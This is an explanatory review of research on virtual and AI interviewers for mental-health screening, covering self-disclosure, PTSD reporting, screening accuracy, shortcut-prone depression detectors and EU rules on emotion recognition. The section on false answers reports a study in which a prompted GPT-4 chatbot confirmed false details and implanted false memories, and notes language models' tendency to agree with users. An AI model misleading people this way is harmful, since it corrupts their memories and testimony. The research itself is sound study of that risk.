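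Two coders divided the answers into statements and rated the intimacy of each. "I am 30 years old" was rated low, "I like to go shopping" medium, and "I feel most guilty about cheating on my girlfriend" high. The interviewer's manner had no significant effect on the number of words people spoke or on highly intimate statements. It did affect the total score for medium intimacy, which averaged 33.2 when the interviewer disclosed throughout, 23.5 when it stopped after three questions and 29.1 when it disclosed nothing. The difference between full disclosure and no disclosure was not significant (d of about 0.26).

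Reciprocity seemed to work mainly when the interviewer also nodded. People who met a nodding character that talked about itself scored 49.3, against 27.7 for a character that talked about itself but didn't nod. When the interviewer was only a voice, talking about itself seems to have lowered scores. The published averages imply a score of about 22.7 when the voice talked about itself and 32.6 when it didn't. Kang and Gratch suggested that people expect a life story from something that looks human but not from a disembodied voice. Moon's text-only computer doesn't fit this explanation, since it had no human appearance.

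People's opinions of the interviewer didn't match their behavior. They liked the fully disclosing interviewer less than the one that said nothing about itself, even though they were less embarrassed with it (2.5 against 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 8). They also thought they had given less personal answers to the nodding character than to the other two, although the coders gave those answers the highest medium-intimacy scores. A designer who relied only on questionnaires would have dropped the version that got people to say more.

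Kang and Gratch gave their interviewer a machine's life story, in which it was about three years old and sometimes crashed, to avoid the ethical objections to inventing a human one. This only partly worked, because the character also claimed to feel fury and described waiting for days with nobody to talk to. Invented human stories appeal to users, however. In a 2009 study of exercise counseling by Bickmore, Schulman and Yin, people more enjoyed talking to a character that told a fictional human life story as its own than to one that presented it as somebody else's. Reciprocity may also help explain why students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment felt close to an AI that said so much about its supposed self.

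### Small talk and sympathy

Moon's finding about question order supports Ellie's practice of starting with easy questions. In 2020, Lee and colleagues spent several weeks testing a chatbot that combined a gradual start with reciprocity. It chatted about favorite holidays and visits to the zoo before asking anything sensitive. One version shared deep "feelings" and past experiences during the small talk, while another shared less, and less intensely.

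*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 25 experiments, including Lee's chatbot study, with 4,525 participants in all. The experiments tested conversational skills such as empathetic replies, small talk, self-disclosure and humor. Agents with more of these skills got clearly better ratings (g = 0.45, where g is a version of d that corrects for small samples), but the effect on use was small and not significant (g = 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.26). The measure of use combines several things, including how much people told the agent and whether they intended to use it again, so it is only a rough guide to disclosure. The results fit the robot experiment, in which ratings also improved more clearly than depth.

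Qin and colleagues judged 11 of the 25 experiments to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. They left out animated characters and robots, so the averages may not apply to Ellie. Their analysis of health outcomes, which include readiness to open up to a mental health professional, used only three experiments. The average effect was 0.18 when the experiment with Lee's chatbot was included and zero when it was excluded. The effect on use was also smaller in more recent studies. Qin and colleagues think this may be because these skills have lost their novelty or because users now expect more.

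Researchers have tested sympathy more often than any other skill. In 18 of the 31 experiments in Qin and colleagues' wider review, the agent gave empathetic replies. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to robots they considered more empathetic. The disclosure may have caused the impression, though, since someone who has just told a robot about a difficult week may come to see it as sympathetic. They also cite stronger evidence from a comparison of two versions of a language-model agent, in which people wrote longer and more positive messages to the empathetic version than to the neutral one. But longer messages are not necessarily more intimate, and more positive ones are not particularly useful in a screening interview.

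### Follow-up questions

Nods and "uh-huh" are generic responses that suit any story. Gratch and colleagues cite an experiment by Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) that suggests such responses aren't always enough. People telling emotional stories about their own lives expected listeners to react to the key moments, and struggled to tell the story well when listeners didn't. A follow-up question reacts to a particular moment and invites the speaker to continue. Ellie's continuation prompts only invite the speaker to continue, because her rules are based on the length and tone of an answer.

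Few of the experiments on rapport have tested follow-up questions. Kang and Gratch's interviewer never replied verbally to what people said, which they thought might be why it failed to elicit more highly intimate statements. Tran's robot was told not to ask any follow-up questions. Only one experiment in Qin and colleagues' review gave an agent the skill of asking open-ended questions. That agent, a chatbot for smokers, also used several other skills, yet people found it no more empathetic than a plainer version and were no more motivated to quit.

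The best evidence for follow-up questions comes from the randomized web surveys, in which chatbots that asked people to elaborate got more detailed answers. Those surveys dealt mainly with opinions, which people have little reason to hide. Someone who gives a vague answer about a traumatic event may be glad to be asked for more, or may have been vague on purpose. In the second case, a skillful follow-up would increase disclosure by overcoming the person's reluctance, and a counselor would hesitate to do that at a first meeting.

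### How human should it look?

Pickard and Roster's students disclosed more to a computer without a face, but another experiment found the opposite. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), Schlögl and his colleagues Anna Stock and Aleksander Groth randomly assigned 178 people to a text chatbot represented by a stylized photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People gave longer and more revealing answers to the chatbot with the woman's photo, mainly when it asked about their greatest fears. The robot had the largest share of people who skipped or dodged at least one question, 15.15% (10 of 66), against 11.54% (6 of 52) for the circle and 10.00% (6 of 60) for the woman. These differences come down to a handful of participants.

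The two results may differ because Schlögl's photo stayed still while people typed in private, whereas Pickard and Roster's character was animated and spoke. Schlögl also suggests that a still image avoids the "uncanny valley", the eerie feeling people get from a figure that is almost human. In Kang and Gratch's counseling experiment, a character that stared without nodding drew no more medium-intimacy disclosure than a voice alone (24.9 against 27.2), while one that nodded drew more than either (33.8). Giving a talking agent a face may do little to increase disclosure if the face doesn't respond.

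*Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports a similar dependence between features in text chatbots. Nonverbal cues on their own made a chatbot seem less human, but they made it seem more human when it also had a human identity or used human-like language. The effect also depended on the chatbot's task and on how inclined a person was to see human qualities in things. Designers therefore can't assume that each human-like feature they add will make a chatbot seem more human. How human a chatbot seems is also different from how much people confide in it.

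Socially anxious people may open up more than others to an animated character. Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, had 108 people answer ten personal questions while pretending to look for a roommate. The interviewer appeared on ordinary video, on video filtered to reduce the face to outlines, or as the Rapport Agent. With the Rapport Agent, each additional standard deviation of social anxiety was associated with 0.48 standard deviations more disclosure, after controlling for self-consciousness. Anxiety and disclosure were not significantly related with either kind of video.

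This result is notable because anxious people usually disclose less than others face to face. But the researchers told participants that another participant was controlling the Rapport Agent and would see them as a character too. The result is therefore about talking to a stranger when both people appear as characters, not about confiding in a machine. A fair test of whether anxious people prefer the character would also compare the three relationships directly. With only 36 people in each group, one relationship could easily be significant and another not, even if they barely differed.

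### The cost of seeming like someone

If people apply social rules to machines out of habit, we would expect them to return an agent's confidences, which helps an interviewer, but also to try to make a good impression on it, which doesn't. Kang and Gratch's 2014 article cites a 2003 experiment by Krämer, Bente and Piesk in which people chose between an educational documentary and an entertaining program. They were more likely to choose the documentary when a human-like character asked than when the question came as text or as a voice alone. Few people feel much shame about their taste in television, so the pressure to give a respectable answer may be greater when the question is about drinking or guilt.

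The SimSensei experiment, however, suggests that the habit is not entirely mindless. People were less afraid of Ellie's opinion when they were told she was a program, which should not have happened if her face and nods had triggered all the usual social rules automatically. Responses looked more automatic in a 2010 study by von der Pütten and colleagues, which Kang and Gratch cite. Nodding made people tell longer stories, whether or not they thought a person was behind the character. Perhaps people respond to a nod by habit but think about who is listening before they admit to something shameful.

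If so, a designer might use the animated character to build rapport during the easy questions and switch to plain text for the shameful ones, where people risk most by answering. But the switch might feel like being handed a form by someone who had been listening kindly. None of these experiments tried it.

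## Whether people tell machines the truth

A long or intimate answer can still be false, and in most of the experiments described so far the researchers had nothing to check the answers against. When people admitted more stigmatized behavior to a computer than on paper or to an interviewer, researchers usually concluded that people had been more honest with the computer.

*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) discusses the "more-is-better" assumption, which treats higher reporting of sensitive behavior as more accurate. The assumption is reasonable when people have a reason to hide something and no reason to invent it. For example, Gnambs and Kaspar cite surveys that found smoking rates up to 9 percentage points lower than biological tests indicated.

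Researchers often assume that more admissions mean more accurate answers. In *The impact of modes of administration on self-reports of offending*, 181 students were more likely to report offenses when they filled in a survey themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions. The abstract concludes that self-administered surveys are more accurate, although it mentions no police record or other outside check. The conclusion may well be right, but some students might have exaggerated their offenses.

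The assumption fails when people want to look bad, or when they differ in how they want to look. Men and women, for example, may misreport their number of sexual partners in opposite directions. It also fails when the method itself produces false admissions, which Höglinger and Jann demonstrated with a dice game. Online participants privately predicted the roll of a die and won $2 if they said they had been right. One in six should have been right by luck, and the researchers estimated from the extra claims that about 25% had cheated.

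The researchers then asked participants whether they had been honest. Some answered directly. Others considered two questions together, such as whether they had cheated and whether their mother was born in January or February, and said only whether the two answers were the same. Since researchers know roughly what share of people were born in those months, they can estimate the share of cheaters without identifying any of them.

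The indirect technique looked much better than direct questioning because it put the share of cheaters at about 15%, while direct questioning put it below 5%. It got almost 30% of the cheaters to admit cheating, compared with 10% under direct questioning, but it also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. In a group of 100 players with 25 cheaters, that would give about seven true admissions and eight false ones. Confusion probably explains most of the false ones, because the calculation counts half of any group that answers at random as cheaters.

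Ellie's questions are much easier to understand. But her interviews could also increase both true and false admissions, and a higher total would not show how many were false.

### Ellie's interviews with soldiers and veterans

The SimSensei team relied on the more-is-better assumption when it tested Ellie with service members. After a deployment, American service members complete a form called the Post-Deployment Health Assessment. Three of its questions cover the core symptoms of PTSD, which are unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on guard. The answers go into the person's military health record, and many fear they could lose a job or a security clearance if they answer "yes".

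*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies. The first recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, but technical failures left 24. They completed the official form within two days of the other tests. At the study site, they answered the same questions on a computer, with an assurance of confidentiality, and then talked to Ellie alone in a private room. Ellie worked the three topics into a longer interview, and two coders later classified each spoken answer as "yes" or "no".

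The second study recruited 132 service members and veterans in 2014 and 2015, of whom 126 completed both assessments. Unlike the first, it did not use an official form. Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist, a standard questionnaire that rates symptom severity. The table gives the average number of symptoms reported, out of three.

| Group | Official form | Anonymous form | Ellie |
|---|---|---|---|
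| Study 1: National Guard members (24) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Study 2: everyone (126) | not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Study 2: lower scores on the PTSD Checklist (64) | not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Study 2: higher scores on the PTSD Checklist (62) | not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The averages for Study 1 correspond to 19 "yes" answers to Ellie, eight on the anonymous form and six on the official one. Ellie's total was significantly higher than the anonymous form's (p = 0.04) and the official form's (p = 0.01). In Study 2, the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.08). It was highly significant among people with lower scores on the PTSD Checklist and absent among those with higher scores.

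Lucas and colleagues concluded that rapport has an effect separate from that of anonymity. They argued that anonymity could not explain the difference, because the anonymous form and the interview protected people's careers equally well, and that only Ellie could build rapport. They also suggested that Ellie might detect people whose symptoms questionnaires miss.

### What else could explain the difference

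The form and the interview differed in more than rapport, which Lucas and colleagues do not report measuring in either study. In Study 1 the questions also differed. The question on the form was whether a frightening, horrible or upsetting experience had left people constantly on guard or easily startled in the past month. Ellie asked about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled", without mentioning a frightening experience. Someone who had jumped at a slammed door could truthfully answer no on the form and yes to Ellie.

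Study 2 used Ellie's wording on the anonymous form. The gap between Ellie and the form fell from 0.46 symptoms to 0.16, which suggests that wording explained part of the first result, although the participants were also different. The new form was a little awkward because people had to answer yes or no to a request that began "Can you tell me about". Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the open-ended questions may have encouraged disclosure, and propose testing this with a written form that lets people answer in their own words.

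Everyone filled in the anonymous form before meeting Ellie, so a person who ticked "no" to nightmares might have remembered one by the time she asked. Lucas and colleagues point out that some Guard members completed the official form last and still reported more to Ellie. This reasonably defends the comparison with the official form, but they concede that it doesn't defend the comparison with the anonymous one, on which their argument about rapport depends. Randomly assigning half of the participants to meet Ellie first would have settled whether the order affected their answers.

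The coders also had to reduce spoken answers to "yes" or "no". They agreed every time, so the rules were clear, but they could have agreed on a mistaken reading. For example, they coded "yes" for avoidance when a participant described trying to leave situations and avoid "those people", though in the published extract the participant doesn't connect this to a traumatic event. Professionals can make this kind of error too. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians who rated recordings of simulated psychiatric interviews tended to infer symptoms that an expert panel did not find.

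The result for people with lower scores on the PTSD Checklist has a further weakness. The checklist covers much the same symptoms as the anonymous form, and people filled in both at the same visit, so anyone who understated their symptoms or forgot a bad night on one probably did the same on the other. Selecting people with low checklist scores therefore also selects people with low scores on the anonymous form, including some whose scores were too low by accident. Their scores would tend to rise on a different kind of test even if it were no better, an effect called regression to the mean.

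Regression to the mean should also lower the scores of people who had scored high. The results fit an explanation in which Ellie's interview added about 0.16 reported symptoms for everyone, while regression to the mean added about 0.2 in the lower group and subtracted about 0.2 in the upper one. They also fit Lucas and colleagues' explanation that people in the lower group had been hiding symptoms.

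The 64 people in the lower group gave about 11 "yes" answers on the form and 34 to Ellie. The additional 23 could be symptoms they had concealed, but in a group with few signs of PTSD, one would also expect ordinary bad dreams and dislikes to make up a large share of the "yes" answers. Only an outside diagnosis could decide between these explanations, and neither study had one.

Some details favor Lucas and colleagues. Ellie's interviews were on video, and a face is harder to anonymize than a tick on a form, so participants had some reason to be more guarded with her. Study 2 may also have been a weak test of fear for one's career. Judging by the published standard errors, only about 17 of the 126 participants were on active duty, and veterans no longer have a military job to lose. I expect the largest gain among people still serving, but the study was too small to show it.

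### Answers checked against records and tests

Answers are easier to check when the behavior leaves evidence. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter and colleagues randomly assigned university graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice or a web survey, and compared their answers with university records. According to Höglinger and Jann, false denials of poor grades were most common with the live interviewer, which supports the idea that people are franker without a listener. But they remained common in the other two groups.

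*Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* (Phoo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of sexual behavior in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The studies compared people who listened to recorded questions on a computer and entered their answers privately with people surveyed in other ways, mostly face-to-face interviews. People were more likely to report forced sex to the computer in all eight comparisons, and multiple partners in ten out of 14. The evidence from biological tests is less favorable to computers.

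Three of the studies also tested participants for signs of recent sex or for a sexually transmitted infection, which allowed five comparisons of accuracy between computer and face-to-face interviews. Three comparisons showed no significant difference, one favored the computer, and one favored the interviewer. *Change in condom and other barrier method use* reports that one of the three studies, in Zimbabwe, interviewed 450 women by computer and 460 face to face, and that the results did not differ significantly.

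A South African study in the review measured both what people admitted and how accurate their answers were. The odds of reporting more than one partner were 6.4 times as high with the computer as with an interviewer. Yet women who used the computer were only slightly less likely to deny recent sex when a test had detected semen (a ratio of 0.8, p = 0.10). The extra reports of partners may still have been true, since the test checked only answers about recent sex. But treating more admissions as more honesty would have suggested a large gain, while the only answers the researchers could check showed a small and uncertain one.

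Phoo and colleagues also mention that where health care is scarce, people may overstate their risks in the hope of getting care through a study. Patients who want treatment for depression could have the same incentive to exaggerate, and an interviewer might add to it by responding warmly to each new symptom.

### Screening compared with a diagnosis

No blood test can confirm depression or PTSD, so the closest substitute is a diagnosis by a qualified clinician who has interviewed the person separately. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that few benchmarks for language models combine open-ended interviews with diagnoses from a structured clinical interview.

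Researchers usually describe a screening test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Sikström and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 303 people and compared its conclusions, along with the results of standard questionnaires, with diagnoses that participants said they had received from a clinician.

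| Condition | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Questionnaire sensitivity | Questionnaire specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Depression | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The AI interview did somewhat better than the questionnaires, but its accuracy was modest. In a group of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have PTSD, the AI would flag about 38 of the 50 and miss 12. It would also flag about 266 of the 950 people without PTSD, so only one in eight of those flagged would have it. When screening for depression, it would wrongly flag more than half of the people who don't have it.

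The article also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for PTSD. Kappa measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance, and the sensitivity, specificity and 98 reported PTSD diagnoses imply a value of only about 0.43. The 0.74 is close to the proportion of cases in which the AI and the reported diagnosis agreed, so it is probably mislabeled.

Participants' reports of their diagnoses are also an imperfect standard. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember a diagnosis, that clinicians vary in quality, and that a few participants may have told the AI their diagnosis. In those few cases, the AI would look accurate without having inferred the diagnosis itself.

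*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Language models that assessed depression and anxiety had sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.93 and specificity between 0.80 and 0.96. Many of the studies measured accuracy against questionnaires, and some had a model analyze existing text without interviewing anyone. Such studies can't show whether people are franker with a machine. If a man told a chatbot about symptoms he had hidden on the questionnaire, the chatbot's correct assessment would count as an error.

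*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI interviewing system against psychologists' judgments. A language model with clinical instructions and reference tools interviewed 49 people in Persian, and the same model with simpler instructions interviewed another 52. A second component read each transcript and either proposed a diagnosis for an expert to review or declined to. Two psychologists read the same transcripts without knowing which version had conducted the interview. The decision on whether to propose a diagnosis matched theirs in 79.6% of cases for the fuller system and 65.4% for the simpler one. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

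Comparing the program's conclusions with those of psychologists who had only the transcript is a reasonable test of how well the program interprets a conversation, but it can't detect a lie. If a woman told the program that she slept well when she didn't, the program and the psychologists would reach the same wrong conclusion.

Mohammadi and colleagues got around this by also testing their system on simulated patients, whose conditions they knew. They turned clinical records into profiles for a language model to play, with rules about which facts the patient would volunteer, reveal only if asked directly, or withhold at first. The fuller system's first-choice diagnosis was exactly right in 60.5% of 81 cases, compared with 51.9% for the simpler system. Tests with simulated patients can show whether an interviewer asks the right questions, but not whether a real person would feel safe enough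 to answer them.

An independent interview by a clinician would be a better check. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) uses this design for a voice agent that asks about symptoms of dementia. Some participants were then interviewed as usual by a clinician who had not seen the first interview, on the same day or up to three months later. The same approach would suit PTSD, provided that half of the participants saw the clinician first. In *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026), soldiers only watched a demonstration of an Arabic-speaking character that screens soldiers for PTSD. They mostly approved of it, but this is little evidence of whether they would tell the character the truth.

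### Interviewers that create false answers

People can also give false answers that they believe. Memory is easy to influence, and a witness can come to remember a detail because an interviewer mentioned it. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus established much of this in studies of questioning by humans. She also co-wrote *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a chatbot can have the same effect.

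Two hundred people watched a silent video of an armed robbery and were randomly assigned to one of four groups of 50. One group got no questions at this stage. Another completed a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these five asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script. The last group talked to a chatbot that was based on the language model GPT-4 and commented on each answer. All participants then answered questions about the video, and nearly all answered them again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people accepted.

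| Questioning after the video | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the survey, so the difference came from the language model's comments rather than from a machine merely mentioning false details in conversation. When a participant agreed that there was a camera near the car, the language model confirmed it and added that the footage could help identify the robbers. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. That participant later reported having seen one.

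The chatbot did this because Chan and colleagues had prompted it to treat the false details as consistent with the evidence and to encourage people who accepted them. The experiment therefore shows what a misleading interviewer can do, but not how often an ordinary one misleads people by accident. Some participants may also have deferred to what they thought were police records without their memories changing. The effect was still present a week later, which makes politeness alone a less likely explanation, though the gap between this group and the people who had not been questioned had narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4.

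The risk still applies to counseling interviews, because many language models tend to agree with users, and a supportive reply can easily confirm something the user is unsure about. Suppose a woman says that she may have been followed home once but isn't sure. "That sounds frightening" responds to her feelings, but "Being stalked is a terrible thing to go through" treats the event as certain. Ellie's recorded remarks could not introduce a detail like that, although her invitation to talk about "any bad dreams you've had" does suggest an answer.

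*The AI interviewer* notes that evaluations often rely on user satisfaction or diagnostic accuracy and overlook whether the follow-up questions are leading. A person who picks up a false belief from leading questions may still be satisfied, and may sound more convincing to the next interviewer. With a recording or transcript, a clinician can at least check whether the patient or the program mentioned a detail first.

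## What the machine infers beyond what people say

People who hide a symptom may still show it. A man can say he is fine in a flat voice while staring at the floor, and an experienced clinician will probably notice. The SimSensei team wanted software to pick up such signs while Ellie interviewed participants. The system gathers what participants choose to tell her and also measures their faces, voices, timing and choice of words. A participant who declines to answer a question about sleep may still sound tired, because a voice is hard to control. Only what participants choose to tell Ellie is self-disclosure, because they don't convey the rest knowingly.

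### Turning video and sound into distress indicators

DeVault and colleagues call these signs distress indicators, and define them as verbal and nonverbal behaviors correlated with depression, anxiety or PTSD. Earlier clinical research had linked depression to slow speech, long silences, a downward tilt of the head, and more frequent use of "I" and negative words. The team added its own observations from the face-to-face interviews and asked experts, including trained clinicians, which behaviors they would use to reach a diagnosis. It then prioritized behaviors that were both informative and practical for a computer to detect. A clinician may notice that a patient has stopped combing their hair, for example, but the team thought this too hard to measure automatically.

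The measuring system, MultiSense, combines the output of several existing programs. Some track the position and angle of the head, the direction of gaze, and the strength of expressions such as joy, anger and disgust. Another analyzes the sound of the voice. MultiSense synchronizes these streams and calculates figures such as how strongly someone is smiling or what share of the time they are speaking. The system uses these figures to time Ellie's nods and smiles, and can summarize them at the end of the interview. A summary of head movement, for instance, might show how much the readings vary around their average, so a person who nods and looks around would get a higher figure than one who sits still. DeVault and colleagues imagined clinicians comparing a patient's figures with those from the previous week or month.

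The early findings came mostly from the sessions in which hidden people operated Ellie. Participants who scored positive for depression varied their head movements less and were less expressive, which fits clinical descriptions of depression as slowed movement and emotional flatness. Their voices also differed on two measures, the normalized amplitude quotient and peak slope, which researchers use to place a voice between breathy and tense. Stratou, Morency and colleagues report in *A Demonstration of the Perception System in SimSensei* that reduced facial expression was a sign of depression in both men and women. Morency and colleagues wrote that the automated system could produce similar results.

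These are differences between group averages. Someone may also sit still because they are shy, tired or uneasy in front of a camera, so even a real difference between groups can be a poor guide to any one person.

### The DAIC interviews

The project's recordings became the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC), which Gratch and colleagues described in 2014. Most outside researchers use a subset called DAIC-WOZ, which has 189 of the interviews that operators conducted through Ellie, with audio, transcripts, and numerical descriptions of facial movement and gaze. The team withheld the videos to protect participants' identities. A later extension, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, some conducted by the automated Ellie.

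Participants in DAIC-WOZ also completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Scores run from 0 to 24, and researchers usually label anyone with 10 or more as depressed. These labels, which are not clinicians' diagnoses, put 56 of the 189 participants in the depressed group.

Programs trained on these labels therefore learn to predict how people answered an eight-question form. Even a detector that matched the labels perfectly would give a clinic no more information about depression than the form itself. As with chatbots judged against questionnaires, a detector that correctly flagged someone who had hidden their depression on the form would be marked wrong. So DAIC-WOZ can't show whether a program can detect what people conceal, which was much of the reason for building one.

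Recordings of clinical interviews are scarce, and researchers have used those in the DAIC-WOZ corpus heavily. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) estimated in *DAIC-WOZ* that papers on the corpus and on SimSensei had been cited more than 1,000 times.

### Detectors that read the interviewer's questions

Many of the detectors trained on DAIC-WOZ analyze the transcripts. Some researchers gave their programs both Ellie's and the participant's words, reasoning that the questions would help a program interpret the answers, and they generally reported better results. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the questions revealed the labels. They trained Longformer, a language model suited to long documents, and a graph network, which learns from the links between words and the interviews they appear in. They trained one version of each on only the participants' answers and another on only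 Ellie's prompts.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who belong in the group) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The table shows the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups, on 35 interviews that the programs had not trained on. The highest possible score is 1. Readers can also work out from the scores how many people each program misclassified.

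| Program | What it analyzed | F1 | Mistakes among 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participants' answers | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's prompts | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | Participants' answers | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | Both, flagging people only when the two versions agreed | 0.90 | 3 |

For the graph network, the prompts' advantage amounts to one person. It is still remarkable that the prompts worked at all, because they contain nothing the participant said.

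One interview shows how the operators' questions revealed the label. Ellie asks whether the participant has been diagnosed with depression, and the participant describes being diagnosed at about the age of ten. The operator then has Ellie ask "do you still go to therapy now" and, when the participant says no, "why did you stop". The graph network based its classification on four questions from this part of the interview, but not on the question about the diagnosis, which Ellie could ask people in either group. An operator would have had little reason to ask why someone had stopped therapy unless that person had mentioned having it.

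A program given only the questions can therefore infer the participant's "yes" from what Ellie asks next. Longformer scored 0.84 when given only the second half of Ellie's prompts, where such questions usually come, and 0.60 when given only the first half. The program had indirectly picked up something the participant openly told the interviewer, rather than a hidden sign of depression. This shortcut would stop working in a clinic where the interviewer asked everyone about therapy.

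Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same flaw in E-DAIC and in a set of Italian interviews led by human interviewers. In the Italian interviews, Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words alone and 0.79 from the participants' words. They also tested the DAIC-WOZ programs on that dataset's official test set, 47 interviews that had not been used to choose the programs' settings. The graph network's score fell to 0.62 with the prompts and 0.59 with the answers. Longformer now did better with the answers (0.68) than with the prompts (0.53). The prompts don't always produce the higher score, and the high scores on the 35 interviews had overstated how well the programs worked with either source of text.

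Watawana and colleagues suggest training the programs only on participants' words. This removes the operators' choices from the training data, but participants still say things like "I've been seeing a therapist". A program could score well by spotting such statements, which a clinician could also do by reading the transcript.

### How accurate detectors are with new people

Detectors that analyze the voice have a similar problem. Some published ones exceed 90% accuracy on DAIC-WOZ. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they do so by recognizing individual speakers. Researchers often cut each interview into short segments, and if segments from the same person end up in both the training and the test data, a program can learn to match that person's voice to the label "depressed".

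Yeh and colleagues tested programs that classify people as depressed or not depressed from their speech, using 714 segments from 38 people. They trained each program twice on the same number of segments, once including other segments from those 38 people and once with none. One program was 97.65% accurate when its training included those speakers and 58.74% accurate when it didn't. Across all the programs, accuracy on unfamiliar speakers ranged from about 54% to 70%. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for about 70% of the 189 participants, since 133 are in the non-depressed group. The most accurate programs could also identify the speaker among the 38 people more than 90% of the time. Training a program to disregard the speaker's identity helped only a little.

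This is a particular problem for DeVault and colleagues' idea of following patients over time. A program that has learned a patient's voice may repeat the old label after the patient has recovered, or miss a relapse.

Researchers have also tried to get around the shortage of recordings by combining collections, but this introduces another shortcut. In *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) combined five collections in English, Italian and Chinese, with 590 speakers in all. The share of people labeled depressed ranged from 11% in one collection to 52% in another. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

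Suppose, with invented figures, that collection A has 100 people, 50 of them depressed, and collection B has 100 people, 10 of them depressed. A program gives everyone in A a high score and everyone in B a low one, without considering anything else. The 60 depressed and 140 other people form 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs. The program ranks a pair correctly when the depressed person is from A and the other is from B, which happens in 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs. It ties when both come from the same collection, in 50 × 50 + 10 × 90 = 3,400 pairs, and each tie counts as half:

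AUC = (4,500 + 3,400 / 2) / 8,400 ≈ 0.74

The program looks fairly good even though it can't tell apart any two people in the same collection. For the five real collections, the same calculation gives 0.697. Polak and colleagues found that programs could identify which collection a recording came from at least 97.5% of the time, presumably by the language, the microphone or the task. Their detectors had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73 when the collections were mixed for training and testing, but between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing, when tested on a collection left out of training. These were simple detectors built on fixed descriptions of the sound, so a more heavily trained system might do better.

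Other results are better. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) reports that detectors performed only modestly worse when moved from the general population to people with multiple sclerosis. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) notes that detectors transfer reasonably well between European languages but often fail between distant ones, such as Chinese and English. How well a detector works with one new group is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work with another, and a clinic would have to test it on its own patients before relying on it.

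### European law on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned emotion-inference systems in workplaces and educational institutions. In Recital 44, lawmakers gave the systems' limited reliability as one reason, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations and that the systems don't generalize well.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets the ban as covering systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, gestures and the way a person types. A system that detects a smile falls outside the ban unless it concludes from the smile that the person is happy. The ban also covers the use of these systems on job applicants and on people applying to a school or university. A call center may not use voice analysis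 to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger.

The Commission reads the law's exception for medical and safety purposes narrowly. Therapeutic use means using approved medical devices, and employers may not monitor general stress or wellbeing. The guidelines rule out systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education. An employer who used Ellie's camera and microphone to look for depressed staff would therefore be breaking the law.

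A hospital could use the same system on its patients. Outside work and education, the AI Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, so it is allowed under conditions such as human oversight. It is less clear whether a depression detector always counts as emotion recognition. The guidelines say that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, yet they treat detecting depression at work as prohibited.

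Most of the conditions for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition elsewhere | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
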